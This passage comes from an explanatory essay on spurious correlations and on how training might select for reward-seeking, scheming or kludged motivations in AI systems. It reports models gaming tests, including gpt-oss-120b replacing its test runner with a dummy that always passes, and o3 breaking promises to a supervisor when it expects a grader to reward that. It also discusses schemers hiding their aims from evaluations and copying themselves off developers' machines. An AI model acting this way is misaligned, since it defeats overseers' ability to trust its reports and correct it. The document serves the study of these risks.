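In language researchers' debate about the same problem, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position, arguing in *Competency Problems* that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in tasks that require understanding language. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it might be negated or sarcastic. In an ideal dataset with two labels, each label would therefore be equally likely given any single word.

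Their model of data collection explains why real datasets differ from this ideal. If people discard a share r of the negative examples containing "amazing", the probability that a remaining example with that word is positive is:

1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, this is 2/3. Collecting more examples in the same way does not bring it back to 1/2.

Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to classify film reviews accurately. They object to it when the task is meant to test whether a machine understands language. So even on the strictest view, whether a model should rely on the word depends on the purpose.

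Eisenstein compares this view with counterfactual invariance, the causal requirement that changing the feature would not change the label. Neither implies the other. For example, if most pizza reviews are positive and most sushi reviews are negative, the word "pizza" helps predict sentiment, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" does not change the sentiment.

The opposite case needs four phrases that occur equally often:

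| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| was delicious | Positive |
| wasn't disappointing | Positive |
| was disappointing | Negative |
| wasn't delicious | Negative |

Each word appears equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label, yet changing any one word reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that nobody can define spuriousness meaningfully without knowledge of the subject matter, such as the fact that a film's cast does not determine whether a review of it is positive.

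Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that the argument about single words also applies to pairs of words, since a longer context can change their meaning too. But balancing the pairs in the table would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. They also defend some unstable correlations. In 2022, "Joe Biden" was the best answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" when the question gave no date, although it was wrong for 2019. A system that did not learn such defaults would understand language less well.

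### Irrelevant features and insufficient ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two kinds of feature that other researchers had grouped together. They use two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, among examples that have both.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

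They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label. The word "not" is often necessary for one sentence to contradict another, but it is not sufficient. The same distinction applies to the game agents:

| Feature | Target | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director's name | Positive review | No | No |
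| "Not" | Contradiction | Often | No |
| End wall | Reward in CoinRun | No | No |
| Key | Opened chest | Yes | No, a chest must be left to open |

Both the wall and the key are spurious by this definition, but an agent can safely ignore only the wall. An agent that ignored keys would never open a chest, so it has to learn when keys are useful. Joshi and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict, because context can change the effect of almost any feature in language.

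Their experiments show why the difference matters. They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One feature, a pair of exclamation marks that the researchers had added to some examples, was irrelevant. The other, the number of words the two sentences shared, is often necessary but not sufficient. Removing information about the exclamation marks from a model's internal representation hardly affected its accuracy, but removing information about shared words made it much less accurate on the hardest examples.

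How much a model seems to rely on an insufficient feature also depends on the test. Joshi and colleagues used two sets of sentence pairs. In both sets, the sentences in each pair shared most of their words, but the second did not follow from the first. The same model was right on 56.2% of one set and 93.6% of the other. The harder set contained constructions that were rare in training, so the model's errors did not all come from relying on shared words.

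### How researchers decide in practice

Bell and Wang examined 65 machine-learning papers to see how researchers decide which correlations are spurious. They found four standards, and the researchers often left these implicit:

- **Relevance:** the correlation should be relevant to the task.
- **Generalizability:** it should hold for new data.
- **Human-likeness:** a person doing the task would use it.
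- **Harmfulness:** using it should not cause social or ethical harm.

One of their examples is a system meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image, because hospitals position the token differently and have different rates of pneumonia. The system fails all four standards for different reasons, which suggest different remedies. For example, data from more hospitals might make it generalize better without making it examine lungs as a doctor would.

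In CoinRun, the standards do not all give the same result. The wall is irrelevant to collecting coins, and an agent that relies on it fails when the coins move, but this harms nobody. It is unclear whether a person who had seen only the training levels and knew nothing about coins would do better.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and usually reflects what developers or users expect. This describes well how researchers use the word, but it doesn't follow that every meaning of the word depends on expectations.

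### What the reward code reads

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* explains that collecting the coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun. The program checks whether the character has touched the coin and does not check the wall, so if the character and the coin stay where they are, moving the wall behind them cannot change the reward. At least this fact does not depend on anyone's expectations. It would hold even if every deployed level ended in a coin or the designers secretly cared only about the finish.

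This is the best argument that the wall's correlation with the reward is spurious in itself, and it holds whether or not the program copies the coin's position from the wall's. The code determines what would happen if someone separated the coin from the wall, and the deployment determines whether they are ever separated. We need the first fact to know where the agent might fail, and both to know how often it will.

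Even when the reward rule is explicit code, we can't treat every variable it leaves out as spurious. The keys-and-chests program rewards opening chests and not collecting keys, yet collecting keys is a cause of the reward. Nor can we tell from CoinRun's code whether its designers meant the coin as the goal or as a marker.

A learned reward model weakens the argument further. The model is a network, so finding out which variables affect its output is as difficult as finding out which features an agent uses. While the model stays fixed, those variables are the same in every deployment, but they may not be the ones the designers want to reward. For example, if a reward model gives higher rewards to answers that begin with a stock phrase, the phrase causes the reward and is not spurious in the causal sense, but the designers would still want the agent to stop using it.

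When people supply the reward directly, even the causal facts can change with the setting. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness, and different instructions might have led them to penalize the details they rewarded. The causal facts also depend on whose judgement counts, because a label may stand for what a writer meant or for what a reader understood, as Eisenstein notes. If a reader misses the sarcasm in "amazing", the word causes the reader to give a positive label, although the writer meant the opposite.

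Researchers can still test such systems by changing one property of an input and checking whether the output changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this an invariance test when the analyst believes the property should be causally irrelevant to the label. In CoinRun, the analyst can check that belief against the code. For a goal such as helpfulness, which may not be a single well-defined variable, designers first have to decide which properties of an answer should matter.

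## What changes if the graph describes the training process?

The graphs so far describe the situations an agent meets in training. They omit the training algorithm, which strengthens one way of behaving over another. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) include it in their graph in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They ask how a motivation comes to affect what an AI does after training, and one candidate they consider is a motivation to get the reward itself.

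### From a pattern to influence in deployment

In this model, a cognitive pattern is any computation inside an AI that affects its actions, such as a circuit that makes a robot more likely to grab rubbish when some is nearby. A pattern's influence is how much the AI's actions depend on it. One could measure this by removing the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of the actions change. A motivation for X is a pattern that favours whatever the AI expects to lead to X. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word "motivation" only to predict behaviour, and do not claim that a network has separate parts for beliefs and motivations.

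Their example is an agent that writes code. Its reward on each training task is the number of test cases the code passes plus a score from a reward model:

pattern → actions → test cases passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term effects

1. The pattern makes some actions more likely.
2. The actions affect how many test cases the code passes and what score the reward model gives.
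3. The two numbers add up to the reward.
4. The training algorithm reinforces the actions in proportion to the reward, which strengthens the patterns that produced them. This is selection.
5. The patterns that training has strengthened go on affecting the AI's behaviour when people put it to work.
6. The AI's work may then have lasting effects, such as giving it power.

We can predict how strongly training selects a pattern by working out which actions the pattern would produce, then following the graph's arrows to see how much those actions increase its influence in deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris call this the pattern's fitness.

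### Rewards in a log file

Suppose the agent wants a high number in the log file where the developers record its rewards. The file has no effect on training, but passing test cases raises both the number in the file and the reward that the algorithm uses:

number in the log ← test cases passed → reward used in training → influence in deployment

This graph has the same shape as the barometer graph, with the log in place of the barometer. If the agent's best option is to pass more tests, training strengthens its pursuit of the number in the log. If the agent can edit the log file, it can reach its target number without affecting the reward.

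In general, training selects for seeking an outcome that shares a cause with being selected, as long as the agent pursues the outcome by acting on that cause. A correlation between the outcome and being selected is not enough if the agent's own actions can break it.

The confounding account also relies on a common cause. In CoinRun, that cause is the program that lays out the levels, which the agent can't control, and an experimenter has to move the coin to separate it from the wall. In the coding example, however, the common cause is a result of the agent's own actions, and the agent can separate the log from the reward by learning to edit files. The same motivation can therefore become less fit as the agent becomes more capable.

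### Three kinds of motivation with maximal fitness

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that could all produce the highest possible reward in this graph.

| Kind | What it seeks | Example | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Selection, or a close cause of it | High reward on the current task | Continues to do whatever training would reward |
| Schemer | A consequence of being selected | Power to achieve some long-term aim | Tries to gain lasting power |
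| Kludge | Several narrower things that together earn the reward | Passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reward model in chats | Depends on the mixture |

A schemer does well in training because it needs influence in deployment to get what it wants. If it sees another way to get it, such as copying itself out of the developers' computers, it may take a risk and lose that influence, so it does not always have maximal fitness.

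A kludge can include fixed habits as well as goals. It is weak on new kinds of training task because it has no suitable motivation ready for them. If the agent can still work out what would earn reward there, training strengthens a more general motivation. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motivation for each could be enough.

### More variety can favour the wrong goal

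The intended goal is missing from the table because rewards are often flawed. For example, some test cases are wrong, so an agent that does what the user asked fails them, while an agent that cares only about passing tests writes whatever passes. The intended goal is then less correlated with being selected than the goal of passing tests.

The next table compares this with CoinRun. It assumes, as before, that an agent that runs to the end reaches half of the randomly placed coins by chance, and that the coding agent earns 1 for passing a task's tests and 0 otherwise.

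| Share of training in which the two goals conflict | CoinRun, seek the coin | CoinRun, run to the end | Coding, do what the user asked | Coding, pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2% | 10 | 9.9 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 9.5 | 0.90 | 1 |

In CoinRun, levels that separate the two goals count against the proxy, but coding problems that separate them count against the intended goal. Collecting a wider range of problems would not help if the tests remained wrong, and problems that exposed more of the tests' errors would count further against the intended goal.

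This is a case of faulty feedback, so it isn't goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definitions. But reward-seeking can be a problem even when the reward is correct. An agent that wants reward and knows how to get it then behaves exactly as intended in every training situation, however varied, so training favors neither reward-seeking nor the intended goal.

Mallen and Shlegeris describe two ways to make the intended goal fitter. Developers can correct the reward, or they can change the instructions to match the existing reward, which is called inoculation prompting. For example, if developers tell an agent that only passing the tests matters, the agent can follow that instruction and still get full reward.

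A flawed reward might also change an agent's beliefs instead of its goal. An agent that loses reward for refusing to hard-code an answer to a faulty test may come to believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. It should stop hard-coding them if the developers convince it otherwise, unlike an agent that wants to pass the tests for their own sake.

### What selection does not settle

Several motivations can have maximal fitness, and training rarely continues until only the fittest remain. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add what they call implicit priors, meaning everything apart from selection that makes a motivation more or less likely. Habits from imitating human text are one example. Some priors favour different kinds of motivation:

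- A single general goal may take fewer of the network's parameters to represent than a kludge, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers.
- There are many possible long-term aims, which favours schemers.
- Schemers have to reason about why reward is useful, which takes time and favours the other two kinds.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose an agent follows one pattern in a share p of its attempts and earns A on average, and otherwise earns B. Its average reward is pA + (1 − p)B. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, the log-odds of following the pattern rise at a rate proportional to:

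p(1 − p)(A − B)

If the pattern earns 0.1 more reward than the alternative, this is 0.025 when the agent follows the pattern half the time and about 0.0001 when it follows it once in 1,000 attempts. Training strengthens the pattern 250 times more slowly in the second case, and may end before the pattern has any noticeable effect.

The push toward reward-seeking can add up across tasks if the habit of working out what earns reward transfers between tasks and task-specific tricks do not. In one simple mathematical version of the model, reward-seeking becomes dominant once training includes enough different tasks. Varied tasks might therefore teach a more capable system to seek reward, even though varied coin positions taught the CoinRun agents the intended goal.

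Developers also test a system repeatedly before releasing it, and change its training if they dislike the results. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that this selects against motivations that show up in tests, including simple reward-seeking. This selection may favour the intended goal, but it may also favour a schemer that hides its aims. The order of events in training can matter too. If an early penalty stops an agent from trying a trick, the agent may never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward.

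Oliver Habryka commented under the post that the model leaves out reflection, which may be one of the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. Mallen later agreed that reflection and deliberation might be the dominant cause of those motivations. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than directly from natural selection, and AIs that remember and communicate may similarly develop motivations that training did not select.

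### Several ways to seek fitness

A post from January 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, divides the first kind of motivation further. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation.) One fitness-seeker wants a high reward for the whole episode. Another wants only the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

return at step t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

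Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount (γ = 1), every action has the same return, so the two motivations produce the same behaviour. The behaviour could differ if an agent had a chance to seize control of its reward. Seizing control would probably take many actions, and an agent that cares only about the current action might not cooperate with its own later actions.

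A third fitness-seeker wants influence in deployment for its own sake, even if it has to give up reward. The post proposes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. An agent that wants influence should refuse, and so should one with the intended goal, so the test doesn't distinguish these two. A reward-seeker may also refuse if it doesn't believe the offer.

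If developers find a reward-seeker this way and train against the behaviour, the result might be an agent with the intended goal, but it might also be an influence-seeker or a reward-seeker that has learned to distrust such offers. The environment graph does not show this danger because it omits the developers' decisions about which systems to keep.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) says that current systems' misbehaviour increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, for example when they hard-code answers to tests or play down problems in their work. It also warns that these motivations may be unstable. If one copy of an AI adopts an ambitious goal during deployment, it could pass the goal to other copies through shared memory.

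### Do trained models seek reward?

The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, what users supposedly prefer cannot explain the result.

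They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law as training progressed. When the conflict did not involve the grader, their behaviour changed comparatively little. The increase was uneven, and two of the four main evaluations gave mixed results.

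In a second experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then needed the tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

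In each case the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two open-weight models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the retrained version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

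The o3 evidence comes from only one training run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method also cannot distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, so it cannot separate fitness-seekers from schemers.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined o3's written reasoning during the same run. The model increasingly discussed how its work might be graded or monitored, even in a task where its reasoning stayed about the same length. Successful cheating remained very rare across the training environments, so frequent success at cheating does not seem necessary for this kind of reasoning to grow. The model's motives were often ambiguous from the reasoning.

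Evidence from inside another model supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited training environments differently from others. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

But rewarding a model on exploitable tasks does not always produce a general desire for reward. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on many coding tasks with flaws in their scoring. Both models learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b replaced the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success. In new environments the models cheated more than they had before training, but they often tried one trick and stopped, or failed to look for the file that contained the scoring rule.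 Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of strategies instead of a general drive, though longer or more varied training might have changed that.

This looks more like a kludge, whereas the o3 results look more like fitness-seeking. The selection model allows both, so the evidence supports its list of candidates better than any prediction about which one training will select. The selection model's more distinctive prediction is that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend more on beliefs about the grader while the task stays the same, as happened with o3. An environment graph could include a grader, but the graph alone would give no reason to expect this dependence to grow.

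### CoinRun as a selection process

For CoinRun, the selection graph is short:

pattern → moves → coin touched → reward → influence after training

The table compares three motivations, assuming that each agent is competent and that the one seeking reward knows the rule for earning it.

| Motivation | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Coin elsewhere, program pays for reaching the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
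| Reach the coin | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Move right | 10 | 0, unless it meets the coin by luck | 10 |
| Get reward | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the original training levels all three are equally fit, so in this model the choice among them depends on implicit priors, which here amount to the inductive bias discussed earlier. The model correctly predicts that placing some coins at random will favour pursuing the coin over moving right, but so does the environment graph.

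The selection graph does handle "move right" more naturally. No object on the screen corresponds to it, but the selection model doesn't need one, because a cognitive pattern can be a tendency to take a certain action. Training reinforced moving right because it led to the coin.

The last column shows why moving the coin could never reveal a desire for reward. Separating the coin from the reward requires changing the rule that assigns reward. A desire for reward is a minor concern for the CoinRun agent, which sees only the current screen and has no obvious way to represent how its reward is calculated. It matters more for a language model, which can learn about graders from its training text and reason about them while it works.
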